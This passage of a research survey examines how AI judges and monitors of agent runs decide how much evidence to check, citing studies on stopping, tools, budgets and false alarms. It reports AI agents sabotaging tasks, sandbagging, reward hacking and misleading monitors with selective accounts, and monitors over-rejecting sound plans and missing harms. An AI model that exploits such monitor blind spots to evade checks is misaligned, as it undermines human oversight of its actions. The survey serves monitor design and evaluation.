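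An informative transcript can also justify making fewer checks. In the second section's worked example, the monitor should make two checks before it passes a run. Suppose it reads a transcript first, and that transcripts look suspicious in 67% of harmful runs and 7% of harmless ones, as they did to the transcript judge on the computer-use set. A transcript that looks harmless lowers the probability of harm from 2% to 0.7%. The first check is then worth 0.47, more than its cost of 0.2. If it finds nothing, a second check is worth only 0.02, so the monitor should stop after one.

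That calculation assumes that the transcript and the check fail independently. They don't fail independently if the judge checks only what the agent mentions, as the previous section described. This may have happened with the combined judge on the computer-use set, where it found five fewer harms than the union, but the union's second chance to notice each harm could also explain the gap.

Removing information helps monitors in some cases but not all. *How does information access affect LLM monitors' ability to detect sabotage?* found in three test environments that monitors sometimes do better with less information. But *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that showing a judge the source material behind an answer raised its recall by 32 percentage points.

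Setia and colleagues' data can rule out that a judge simply copies the agent's verdict, but they can't show whether any reduction in checking is sensible or reflects misplaced trust. The agents' accounts in the experiment were selective but truthful. The researchers also tried to test whether a judge would believe a false report that an agent had deleted some data, but the agent refused to write one.

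Replacing the agent's account with a false one would answer only part of the question, because even a sensible judge can't know that an account is false before it checks. A better test would use accounts from several agents and tell the judge how often each agent's earlier accounts had proved wrong. A sensible judge should check more when the agent has a worse record. If it makes the same few checks for every agent, it is trusting the accounts too much.

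## Do AI judges stop when they have enough evidence?

To stop at the right point, a judge has to notice when a question needs checking, keep checking until more evidence isn't worth collecting, and give only a verdict that the evidence supports. Researchers have tested these decisions separately, mostly in agents that search for information or carry out tasks, so the results apply to judges only as far as their decisions are similar.

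### Noticing that a check is needed

An automated judge that enforces rules first has to separate the rules code can check from those that need judgment. Suppose a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Code can check whether a disclosure was on time by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict was material takes judgment. Code that only looks for a mention of a conflict would approve every disclosure that has one, and nobody would look again because the system would have recorded the rule as checked.

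In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and two Claude models to sort 832 such conditions into those that code can settle and those that need a judge. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases. On 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and guidance for US brokers, agreement between pairs of models fell to 0.20–0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Llama wrongly classed 37% of the conditions that needed a judge as ones code could settle. GPT-4o made that mistake with only 1%, but it classed 74% of the conditions that code could settle as needing a judge.

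On the operating rules of a credit agent, all four models leaned towards the riskier error of assigning code to grade conditions that needed judgment. The share of these conditions they assigned to code ranged from 29% (Claude Opus) to 71% (GPT-4o). These shares are rough because there were only 24 such conditions and the rule set marked 20 of them for grading by both code and a judge.

Rules for agents can look easier to check with code than they are. One rule forbids the agent to set the field "customer_consent_logged" to true without explicit consent. Code could read the field, but the agent writes it, so the check would only show what the agent recorded. A judge would have to find the consent itself, for instance in the conversation with the customer. Rhodes therefore accepts a coded check only if it reads records that the agent can't write.

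A model may also identify missing evidence and still not collect it. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models the task of launching a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection, with the option of an inspection first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch earned nothing. The prompts varied the probability of a problem, its severity and the points deducted for an inspection. When a safety report was available on request, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and OpenAI's o3 in 48%.

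The severity of the possible problem had the largest effect on whether models inspected. The o3 model inspected in 15% of runs when the problem was negligible and in 89% when it was serious. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that had room to change. In a separate test with 50 scenarios, every model always inspected when doing so deducted no points and created no duty to fix what it found. When inspection deducted 60 points, the rate fell to 72% for Opus, 33% for GPT-5.5, 32% for Sonnet and 18% for o3.

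Some of these refusals were sensible. If an undiscovered problem always made the launch fail, an inspection would be worth 150 points times the probability of a problem. That is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%, so giving up 60 points to inspect would be a mistake in the first case and worthwhile in the second. But a minor problem wouldn't ruin a launch, which makes inspection worth less and probability less important. The weak response to probability therefore doesn't prove poor reasoning.

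The models' explanations for skipping were nearly all about expected gains and costs, and none expressed a wish not to know. However, the labelling procedure put any explanation containing a comparison in the gains-and-costs category, even if it also fit another, and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. Tafveez then tested the explanations by changing one fact at a time in selected cases where a model had skipped. Removing the price made the models inspect in 91% to 100% of cases. Raising the probability to 70% changed 30% of Sonnet's decisions, although Sonnet mentioned the higher probability in over 90% of its new explanations. Describing the evidence as a report to look for, rather than as scattered records, changed 48% to 80% of decisions, though the explanations often didn't mention the new description.

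These models were taking actions rather than judging, and the prompt told them exactly what they could inspect. A judge must often work out that something is missing, which is harder. But a judge also chooses whether to make the effort to gather evidence, and its stated reason for skipping a check may not be the real one.

### Searching on after a source has failed

Once a judge starts checking, it has to decide when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied this decision with a search tool that the researchers could break on purpose. Agents answered questions that each required two facts and came with a collection of ten paragraphs. An agent had eight actions, and could use each one to search the collection, look up a word or give its answer.

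To simulate a failure, the researchers replaced a search result with a paragraph from an unrelated question. Sometimes the tool failed throughout, sometimes it recovered after one, two or three failures, sometimes it broke down at the third result, and sometimes it never failed. An agent therefore couldn't do well by always giving up immediately or by never giving up.

After each result, the researchers also copied the conversation and asked the copy whether that result was useful or useless. The original agent never saw the question or the reply, so they couldn't influence its next step. The models whose judgments were recorded this way called 97% to 100% of a failing tool's results useless. Most of them also recognised useful paragraphs when the tool worked, so they weren't just calling everything useless.

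Yet five of the seven agents usually kept searching after judging five results in a row useless, and answered at most 7% of the questions where this happened. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one before it ran out of actions. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 of the 284 right.

The agents' stated expectations don't explain this either. Qwen2.5-7B reported at 2,443 points that answering now was the better choice, but it answered at only 267 of them. Llama-3.1-8B answered at 32 of 595 such points.

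Agents also run long, fruitless searches when nobody breaks the tool. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) found that 77% to 94% of search episodes added no new evidence. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as correct ones, but the agents found their last new evidence only slightly later. Harder questions probably account for some of the extra length.

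### Telling a clock from a judgment

An agent that answers after five useless results may have learned from them, or it may always answer at about that time. To separate these explanations, Zhang and colleagues compare decisions at the same step of a run. Their time-matched contrast is

$$\Delta=P(\text{answer}\mid\text{all results useless})-P(\text{answer}\mid\text{latest useless, an earlier one useful})$$

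where "useful" and "useless" are the agent's own judgments.

Suppose an agent has received five results in each of 200 runs. In 100 runs it judged all five useless, and in the other 100 it judged only the second useful. If it answers right after the fifth result in 40 runs of the first group and 10 of the second, $\Delta$ is $0.40-0.10=0.30$. An agent that always answers after the fifth result scores zero, as does one that always waits for the deadline, because each treats both groups the same way. An agent that answers mainly because it has found something useful scores below zero.

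The researchers combine such comparisons over the decisions after three to six results, leaving out the last action, when the agent must answer or fail. They tested this measure, the time-matched contrast, on simulated agents whose rules they knew, along with a simpler measure that compared answering after long and short series of failures. An agent that followed only a clock scored 0.50 on the simpler measure and 0 on the time-matched contrast. An agent that counted useless results scored 0.44 and 0.38, respectively.

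A model with a negative score may still be judging well, because it makes sense to answer once the evidence is good enough. The researchers therefore also estimated the effect of useless results separately from that of earlier useful ones. For the three smaller models, each further useless result lowered the probability of answering by 0.01 to 0.02, so these models did not become more likely to stop as evidence against the tool accumulated.

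### What instructions changed

Zhang and colleagues next tried to supply what the agents might be missing. The table shows the time-matched contrast for four models under each condition.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No addition | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Permission to answer from memory | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.32 | +0.01 |
| Permission and a stated budget | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
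| Permission, budget and a price per call | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Permission and a stated stopping rule | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| Running count of useless results | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.15 | not run |
| Rule enforced by the harness | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

Two of the smaller models behaved almost the same when they were allowed to answer from memory. Qwen3-8B stopped sooner, but indiscriminately. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered 55% of questions before seeing any real result.

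The stated budget came with a countdown and a warning that an unanswered question counted as wrong. Under these conditions, the three smaller models answered more often, mostly with their last action. When the researchers doubled the budget to 16 actions, these models typically waited until the sixteenth to answer. They made about twice as many tool calls on the failing source but didn't answer more questions correctly.

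The smaller models still answered at the deadline when each call lost them 0.05 points and a correct answer earned 1 point. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question when told about the penalty, but whether it stopped did not depend on the evidence. Penalties also changed how much Tafveez's models inspected. So telling a model about a penalty can make it check less without making it better at choosing when to stop.

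The stated rule told the agent to answer after five useless results in a row. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 partly followed it. The other two models answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Agents could have lost count, so in another condition the researchers showed them a running count and asked them to weigh continuing against answering, but this didn't make them stop according to the count.

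### Why the enforced rule worked

In the last condition, the harness applied the rule itself. After the agent had judged five consecutive results useless, the harness removed the search and lookup actions, so the agent could only answer. The positive contrast in the table follows from this design, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so a better test is whether the rule helped.

With the harness, average success across the six patterns of failure and recovery rose by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four models in the table and Claude Haiku 4.5. Doubling the budget no longer changed when most models stopped. The agents could already judge the results and answer, and the harness connected these two abilities by turning a series of judgments into an action.

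Part of the benefit came simply from making agents stop. When the harness acted on random signals with the same rate of "useless" verdicts as the agent's own, Qwen2.5-7B kept about three-quarters of its gain, but Qwen3-8B lost most of its gain. A crude detector that counted the words shared by the question and the result did about as well as the agents' own judgments.

For some models, the budget instruction also matched or beat the enforced rule's success rate, even though it only moved their stops to the deadline. A good success rate therefore doesn't show that an agent stops for good reasons. The rule's threshold of five suited an experiment in which tools recovered after at most three failures. In a further test where tools recovered after five failures, the rule stopped Qwen3-8B just too soon and lowered its success rate by about 21 percentage points.

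More capable models differed in when they stopped. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only one whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help, but it still used up its budget on 29 of the 65 questions where the rule would have stopped it. Qwen3-32B answered from memory on 11% of questions with a failing tool, and turning on a reasoning mode raised this to 97%. In reasoning mode, it also answered before getting any real result on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

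One task, which was close to judging, had the agents decide whether evidence supported or refuted 292 factual claims. The smaller models again rarely stopped after five useless results. The enforced rule raised their success by 13 to 20 points, but a guess was right half the time. A monitor whose database query keeps failing should try another source or abstain rather than guess whether a run is harmful.

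Some agents are also slow to try another source. Zhang and colleagues added a working backup search and told the agents to use it when the main one wasn't useful. When the main search was broken, Llama-3.1-8B had switched to the backup by its fourth action on only 17% of questions, while the two Qwen3 models usually switched after the first useless result.

### Stopping without enough

The same weakness can cause both under-investigation and searching too long. Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined 28,493 runs of search agents on seven sets of questions in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* Their benchmark, SeekBench, counts evidence as good when a search result is both clear and sufficient. The researchers compared GPT-4.1-mini with human experts on a smaller set, then used it to assign these labels.

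In the appendix, agents trained to search by reinforcement learning answered before they had good evidence in 76.5% of runs. In a table in the main text, trained agents answered without ever finding good evidence in 35.3% of runs, down from 63.1% for the untrained model. The two figures for trained agents look inconsistent, because an answer ends the run, so an agent that answers before it has good evidence never gets any. They would be consistent if the 76.5% counted only runs that ended in an answer.

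Either figure describes a habit that hurts accuracy. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% of the time when they answered without support. The measure is imperfect because it compares each result with the search query that produced it, and a result can be sufficient for one step but still leave the whole question open.

Shao and colleagues plotted how quickly agents answered in runs where they had already found good evidence and in runs where they hadn't. The two curves were almost the same for the untrained model and only slightly further apart for the trained ones. Like most of Zhang and colleagues' agents, these agents stopped at times that had little to do with what they had found.

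Search-R1, an agent tested in both experiments, made both errors in each. In SeekBench, it answered without good evidence in 22.6% of runs and found good evidence but never answered in 18.7%. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a failing tool, it answered after one or two searches on 27% of questions and used its whole search budget on 45%.

A judge that always makes six checks can also stop too early in some cases and too late in others. If half its cases need two checks and half need ten, it makes the right number on average but the wrong number in every case. Telling it to check more would help with the hard cases but waste effort on the easy ones.

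Agents also stop early in longer, more realistic work. *DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on updating software projects' user guides after a code change or a reported gap. In 33.1% of 1,267 updates, the agent missed decisive evidence and made a plausible assumption instead. In 30.1%, it edited the first suitable page it found and left other affected pages out of date. The agents could have searched the whole project in every case. Their mistake resembles that of the radiologists who miss a second abnormality after finding the first.

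### A firm verdict on mixed evidence

A judge can stop at the right time and still give a verdict stronger than its evidence supports. *Cherry-pick Override* (Haoran Xu, 2026) tested judges that check factual claims against written evidence. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, was insufficient or was conflicting. Xu gave them all the evidence that human annotators had collected, so they had nothing left to look up.

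Annotators had labelled the evidence for 150 of the claims as conflicting. The judges still chose "supported" or "refuted" for many of these claims, even though the prompt gave detailed conditions for using the "conflicting" label and three examples of its use. The rates ranged from 21% for Mistral Small 4 to 48% for gpt-oss-120b, with GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 near 30%. When Xu only named the four options in the prompt, the rates rose to between 59% and 64%.

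Some of these verdicts may be defensible. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted it for healthy people but raised a concern about prolonged use of N95 masks by patients with lung disease. A panel of three earlier models answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96, and some human reviewers might agree. Nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels, so the rates include disagreements with the dataset that may not be errors.

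Xu also tested whether the judges had overlooked the conflict. In a fresh conversation, each judge was given the same claim and evidence and had to say whether the evidence materially supported both sides, quoting a passage for each. GPT-5.6 Terra identified the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had given a firm verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. These two judges reported a conflict in only about a tenth of the cases where a firm verdict had been correct. The test was unreliable for the other two judges because they often failed to identify conflicts they had reported themselves.

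A direct question may alert the judge to a conflict it didn't consider when it gave its verdict. But Xu found much the same when the judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before deciding. GPT-5.6 Terra had listed evidence for the other side just before about two-thirds of its firm verdicts on conflicting claims, and Claude Sonnet 5 before 70%.

In both experiments, the models recognised a problem with the evidence but did not act on it. Zhang and colleagues' agents kept searching after they recognised that the results were useless, and Xu's judges picked a side despite recognising that the evidence conflicted. The judge described in the first section, which found all 200 customer records and then deferred to a false note, made the same kind of mistake, and better detection of bad evidence would not fix it.

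Two common safeguards worked poorly. A confidence threshold could hardly separate the panel's unjustified verdicts from its correct ones, since their average confidence was 0.90 and 0.93 respectively. Majority voting sometimes removed the right answer. In 13 of the panel's 27 firm verdicts on conflicting claims, two judges outvoted a third that had correctly declined to take a side.

The judges also gave firm verdicts on 9% to 29% of claims with insufficient evidence, although there were only 35 such claims. More searching might settle a claim like this, but it can't remove a real conflict in the evidence. If a monitor's log shows that an agent deleted a file and a backup suggests that it didn't, a reviewer needs to know about both, because a verdict of "no harm" alone would hide the disagreement.

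*DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that adds misleading documents to research tasks, includes examples of both problems. In one run, GPT-5.4 stopped before the records had settled a conflict. In two others, it gave a false answer after seeing a record that refuted it. In one of those two, it also ran more searches than it had needed without the misleading documents. The researchers chose these runs as illustrations, so the runs don't show how common either problem is.

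### Checks that only confirm

An agent may also fail to act on evidence because it settled on an idea before searching. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that search agents mostly looked for support for their own hypotheses instead of following leads from what they had found. When four models retrieved evidence for the right answer, they used it only 25% to 32% of the time. The researchers counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds, so they may have missed subtler influence.

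An experiment with AuditBench, a test in which an agent investigates models with hidden quirks, found a similar habit. The agent, a Claude Sonnet model, could ask a small, cheap model to score responses for signs of misalignment. The experimenter hoped the agent would use the scores early, to decide where to look. It used the tool in every investigation, but 98% of the calls it chose to make scored a single response it had just obtained to test its own hypothesis. When instructed to use the tool early, the agent made more than twice as many calls, but its investigations finished no sooner.

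The scoring model was only moderately accurate, so the agent may have been right not to let its scores guide the investigation. But if the agent would have kept its hypothesis whatever the score, its calls to the model contributed nothing to its verdict, even though a log would show many checks.

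## Do stronger models, more tools and larger budgets give better verdicts?

A developer whose judge checks too little might try a stronger model, more tools or a larger budget. Each has improved some judges' verdicts, but none does so reliably. Whether they help depends largely on whether the judge gains evidence it would otherwise lack.

### Searching a recording with tools

*AGENTHORIZON* (Lù, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested judges on recordings of people doing long computer tasks. Annotators wrote pairs of nearly matching instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one. A recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other one. The failures therefore look like finished work. In one, a person draws, colours and exports a logo containing a pentagon, but the instruction asks for a triangle. The benchmark has 1,373 items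 with a median length of 121 steps, and 523 of the items are successes.

Eight models judged the recordings with and without tools. Without tools, a model received the whole recording in one request. With tools, it had to open the action log and choose which screenshots to view. The table gives results for four of the models on the 528 hardest items, first without tools and then with them. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

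| Model | Successes accepted | Failures rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.4% → 71.8% | 80.7% → 90.0% | 68.6% → 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% → 65.6% | 84.7% → 89.7% | 77.4% → 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 93.8% → 75.3% | 61.5% → 65.4% | 77.6% → 70.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.0% → 61.7% | 57.1% → 31.9% | 60.1% → 46.8% |

Of the eight models, four scored higher with tools and four scored lower. GPT-5.5 improved on both successes and failures. Qwen rejected slightly more of the failures, but it also rejected many more of the successes.

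Lù and colleagues point out that these figures don't isolate the effect of tools, because the whole harness changed. The judges without tools saw every screenshot, shrunk to 512 by 332 pixels, and for Qwen the software also merged each group of four into one image. The judges with tools saw only the screenshots they opened, and each harness handled long histories differently. The choice of harness can affect scores more than having tools does. Qwen scored 71.6% in OpenAI's Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. Still, GPT-5.5 scored higher with tools than without them in both harnesses the researchers tried, while Qwen scored lower with tools in all three.

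The way the researchers chose the hard items may also exaggerate Qwen's loss. They picked items that three open-weight models with tools often got wrong. One of the three was a larger Qwen model, and a smaller Qwen model with tools may well make the same mistakes. On the 683 easier items, where this selection should have favoured judges with tools, Qwen scored 96.0% without them and 93.6% with them. The tools probably didn't help Qwen, but they may have lowered its score by less than seven points.

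### Reaching evidence outside the transcript

The tools in that experiment mostly gave a judge another way to look at a recording it could have received whole. The tools in *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also let the judge see evidence that isn't in the transcript. The benchmark has 155 tasks and 516 agent runs across web search, data systems (files and databases) and office software. For data systems and office software, the researchers replayed each agent's actions to recreate the environment state, which the judge could inspect. For web search, the judge could open the pages that an answer cited.

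With tools, GPT-5 mini's average F1 score rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2's rose from 64.5 to 77.3. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted runs that were sound) with recall (the share of sound runs that the judge accepted). GPT-5 scored 61.0 without tools, so giving GPT-5 mini tools raised the score far more than switching to the larger model would have. But a strong enough model without tools could compete with models that had them. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.0 without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini with tools and only slightly lower than DeepSeek-V3.2 with tools.

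The gain varied with the task. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on presentations and by less than 2 on databases. In a smaller test of other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on web searches and presentations but dropped from 69.8 to 62.7 on file tasks.

F1 doesn't directly count correct rejections of failed runs, so a judge can score well while accepting many of them. On file tasks, tools raised the share of sound runs DeepSeek accepted from 70% to 91%, but it accepted about half of the failed runs either way. A judge that accepted every run would have had an F1 of about 62 on those tasks, slightly more than DeepSeek's 60.3 without tools.

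A fixed program can also read the environment. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) wrote programs that query desktop applications directly, for instance by reading a spreadsheet cell. They compared these programs and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 completed tasks. The programs matched the human verdict on 113 tasks, and the model judge matched it on 95.

The model judge read the agent's reasoning and actions, picked the steps most likely to contain evidence, and examined their screenshots. It could request more screenshots but could not query the application. If an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones, every screenshot may look almost right. The comparison therefore shows the value of access to the application at least as much as that of a fixed program. A model that could run the same queries as the program might have done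 much better.

The programs had other advantages too. Wei and colleagues had already repaired many of them, using disagreements with a model's verdicts to find errors. Before the repairs, the programs agreed with the humans on about 85% of the same set of tasks, compared with 79% for the model judge. The researchers also left 17 tasks out of the benchmark because programs couldn't reliably check them, such as tasks that required seeing whether an arrow joined the right two boxes. Someone also has to list a program's conditions for success in advance, which is hard for a monitor looking for harm nobody expected.

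### Larger budgets

Shi and colleagues also varied how many turns DeepSeek could take before giving a verdict. Its score rose with the limit on every kind of task they tried, most steeply when the limit was low. This fits the worked example in the second section, where the first check was worth much more than the second. Long investigations helped most with presentations and text documents.

A higher limit can help only a judge that would otherwise reach the current one. Setia and colleagues' combined judge ended all its desktop reviews before reaching the limit, so a higher one would not have helped it there.

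More reasoning improves verdicts less reliably than more turns do. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 in *AJ-Bench* with low reasoning effort, 76.0 with medium and 73.8 with high. DeepSeek scored 77.3 without its reasoning mode and 77.1 with it.

Even a very large budget can leave investigators unsure. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR still warned that its analysis agents may have made errors that it hadn't caught, as Hall and Thompson (2026) recount in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*

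A stronger model doesn't remove the problem either. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), AI models and human auditors with AI help tried to identify 33 methods of sabotage. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37.1%, GPT-6 Astra 32.6% and the humans 21.9%. The models probably did better than the humans, though chance could explain the gap. A partial identification earned half credit, so even the best model fully identified at most 37% of the methods.

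### Paying for more context

A larger budget can also pay for giving a judge more material to read. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of doing so. Its judges reviewed the actions of agents that test computer systems for security flaws, and had to flag each action that went beyond what the user had authorised. Five professional security testers labelled 4,897 actions, 7.7% of them as violations. The judges had no tools, so they saw only what the researchers gave them. These are the results for GLM-5.2, the most accurate of the eight judges.

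| What the judge saw besides the proposed action | Violations caught | Flags that were correct | Cost per 1,000 actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| General policy | 0% | 0% | $0.79 |
| Policy and user's request | 79% | 40% | $1.38 |
| The same, plus earlier actions | 87% | 50% | $3.22 |
| The same, plus summaries of their results | 86% | 51% | $4.81 |
| Full transcript | 86% | 53% | $6.01 |

The user's request made the most difference, because users say there which systems are off limits. Adding the list of earlier actions was also good value. Per 1,000 actions, it cost $1.84 more, caught about six more violations and avoided about 24 false alarms. Replacing the list with the full transcript cost another $2.79 and avoided about six more false alarms, but caught slightly fewer violations.

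Four of the eight judges scored their best F1 when given only the policy and the request. With the full transcript, GPT-5.4 mini caught 63% of violations instead of 87%, a smaller share of its flags were correct, and it cost more than three times as much to run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 44% instead of 81%. Sonnet flagged far fewer actions in total, so the transcript seems to have led it to judge more actions acceptable, as the agent's account may have done with some judges in the fifth section. Caldwell and colleagues ran each combination only once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

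### More suspicion without better discrimination

A judge can catch more faults simply by rejecting more of everything. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, built an experiment to detect this. Their monitors had to approve an agent's planned actions before the agent carried them out, and reviewed one, two, three, five or eight actions at a time. Each faulty plan had a sound twin that was identical except for the last action. The researchers scored each monitor by its informedness:

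$$J=\text{share of faulty plans rejected}-\text{share of sound plans rejected}$$

A monitor that rejects everything catches every fault but has a $J$ of 0, and a perfect monitor has a $J$ of 1. Balanced accuracy is $(1+J)/2$, so the two measures rank monitors identically. The table shows how two of the six monitors did on plans for an online shop's customer service.

| Actions reviewed | Llama 3.3 70B: faulty rejected | Llama: sound rejected | Llama: $J$ | Claude Opus 4.8: faulty rejected | Claude: sound rejected | Claude: $J$ |
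|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 76.5% | 41.9% | 0.346 | 98.5% | 3.2% | 0.953 |
| 2 | 79.5% | 19.4% | 0.602 | 100% | 19.4% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 89.5% | 54.8% | 0.347 | 100% | 32.3% | 0.677 |
| 5 | 91.5% | 80.6% | 0.108 | 100% | 74.2% | 0.258 |
| 8 | 97.0% | 93.5% | 0.035 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |

All six monitors discriminated best when they reviewed one or two actions, both in the shop test and in a second environment with several apps. Longer reviews look better only if the sound plans are ignored. Claude was much better than the weaker models at judging single actions, but in longer reviews it also ended up rejecting everything. The shop test had only 31 sound plans, so its rates are imprecise. The decline was smaller in the second environment, where Claude's $J$ fell from 0.658 to 0.289.

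The main cause was missing evidence. When a monitor reviews eight planned actions together, none has happened yet, so it can't see their results. If one action is to look up an order and a later one is to refund it, the monitor can't tell whether the refund uses the right order number. The monitors were instructed that a missing result is never evidence of an error, but they often gave it as a reason for rejection.

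Han and colleagues tested this explanation by supplying the missing results from a correct run. Llama then rejected 29.0% of the sound eight-action plans instead of 93.5%, and its $J$ rose from 0.035 to 0.490. Adding meaningless text instead made no difference, so the added length didn't cause the improvement. In the second environment, supplying results removed only 38% of the rise in false rejections, and the rest remains unexplained.

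These monitors had more to judge and less evidence, so the experiment doesn't show that extra checks make a judge suspicious. On *AJ-Bench*'s file tasks, checking instead led DeepSeek to accept more sound work. Qwen's results with tools in *AgentHorizon*, however, look more like added suspicion.

False alarms can also outnumber real catches when a judge is good at telling misbehaviour from normal behaviour, as they did for the detector of hijacked agents in the third section. Hall and Thompson had AI auditors read transcripts that METR's human reviewers had labelled for misbehaviour. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to get a better score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging cases, however, came from models that researchers had told to sabotage their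 tasks.

OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives GPT-5 a catch rate of 98% on reward hacking and a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would arise if about 3% of runs contained reward hacking. Lowering the flagging threshold would catch more of the remaining cases but add more false alarms. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not yet suitable where almost every case matters.

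### Capacity, inclination and skill

A judge needs the capacity to check (access to the evidence and enough steps to reach it), the inclination to do so, and the skill to choose checks that will settle the question. A stronger model, more tools or a larger budget may improve only one of these.

Most of these results concern what judges were able to see or do. *AJ-Bench* gave judges access to the environment and then more turns in it, and both helped. The model judge in *OpenComputer* had no access to the application's state, and the monitors that reviewed long plans did not have the results of earlier actions. *ScopeJudge* also varied the evidence it gave its judges, though they could only read what they received.

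*AgentHorizon* gives the clearest sign that some judges have little inclination to investigate. Its prompt told the judges to open the recording and look at at least one screenshot. Gemma 4 31B averaged 2.3 tool calls and 1.0 screenshots per recording, close to the minimum, while GPT-5.5 averaged 18.6 calls and 11.9 screenshots. Both models could open the same recordings, although Gemma may also have been bad at using the tools.

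The number of calls doesn't explain the rest of the ranking. Qwen 3.6 27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both averaged 8.1 calls, but Qwen scored 70.4% on the hard items and Gemini 52.1%. GPT-5.4 mini averaged 20.0 calls and scored 69.2%, while Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 9.2 and scored 76.0%. Some of these gaps probably come from how well each model chooses what to open, and others from how well it understands screenshots. Skill doesn't have to depend on model size. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to match the larger Opus 4.6 at auditing.

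Shi and colleagues sorted DeepSeek's errors by cause. When the model judged without its reasoning mode, missing tool calls accounted for 12% or less of its errors on search, file, database and text-document tasks, and for about 20% on spreadsheets and presentations. Far more often, it misread what its tools returned or drew the wrong conclusion from correct evidence. A judge more inclined to check would therefore have avoided only a minority of the errors.

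The categories are loose, however. In one error that the researchers classed as a misreading, the judge had to decide whether an agent had fixed a bug. It read the whole file and focused mostly on the part the agent had changed, but never examined the line with the bug. That looks more like poor skill in choosing what to check.

Some errors don't come from a weak model, too few tools or a small budget. In another case, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each in place. The judge compared all the files, found the seven remaining copies and recognized that the task could require moving them too. It still passed the run, calling the agent's reading of the task "defensible". The AI auditors' false alarms may also have more to do with how a judge interprets evidence than with how much it gathers.

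## How can under-investigation be measured?

Accuracy can't show whether a judge checked enough, because a judge can be right without checking. If 2% of runs are harmful, a monitor that passes every run unread is right 98% of the time. Flagging a faulty run doesn't prove that a judge detected the fault, either. In *trajectory-judge*, one judge saw only a customer's request and the support agent's final reply. Four of the six types of planted fault didn't change the reply, so the judge had no way to detect them. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the sound versions of the same runs just as often.

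Counting tool calls isn't a reliable way to measure under-investigation. On the desktop sessions, Setia and colleagues' judge made nearly twice as many calls without the transcript as with it, but found three fewer harms. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a search agent on 193 claims about facts in Wikipedia, and in 99 of these investigations the agent stopped only because it had started repeating itself.

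Five other measurements come closer to under-investigation. Some already have a record with AI judges, and others are still proposals.

| Measurement | What it shows | Use on AI judges so far |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | Whether the judge opened the decisive evidence | Used |
| Evidence removal | Whether the verdict depends on that evidence | Used on judges that read fixed evidence; proposal for judges with tools |
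| Forced continuation | Whether more checking improves the verdict | Proposal; used on search agents |
| Re-examination | How many faulty cases the judge passed | Used |
| Seeded cases | Which known faults the judge catches | Used; planting faults a set number of checks deep is a proposal |

### Evidence coverage

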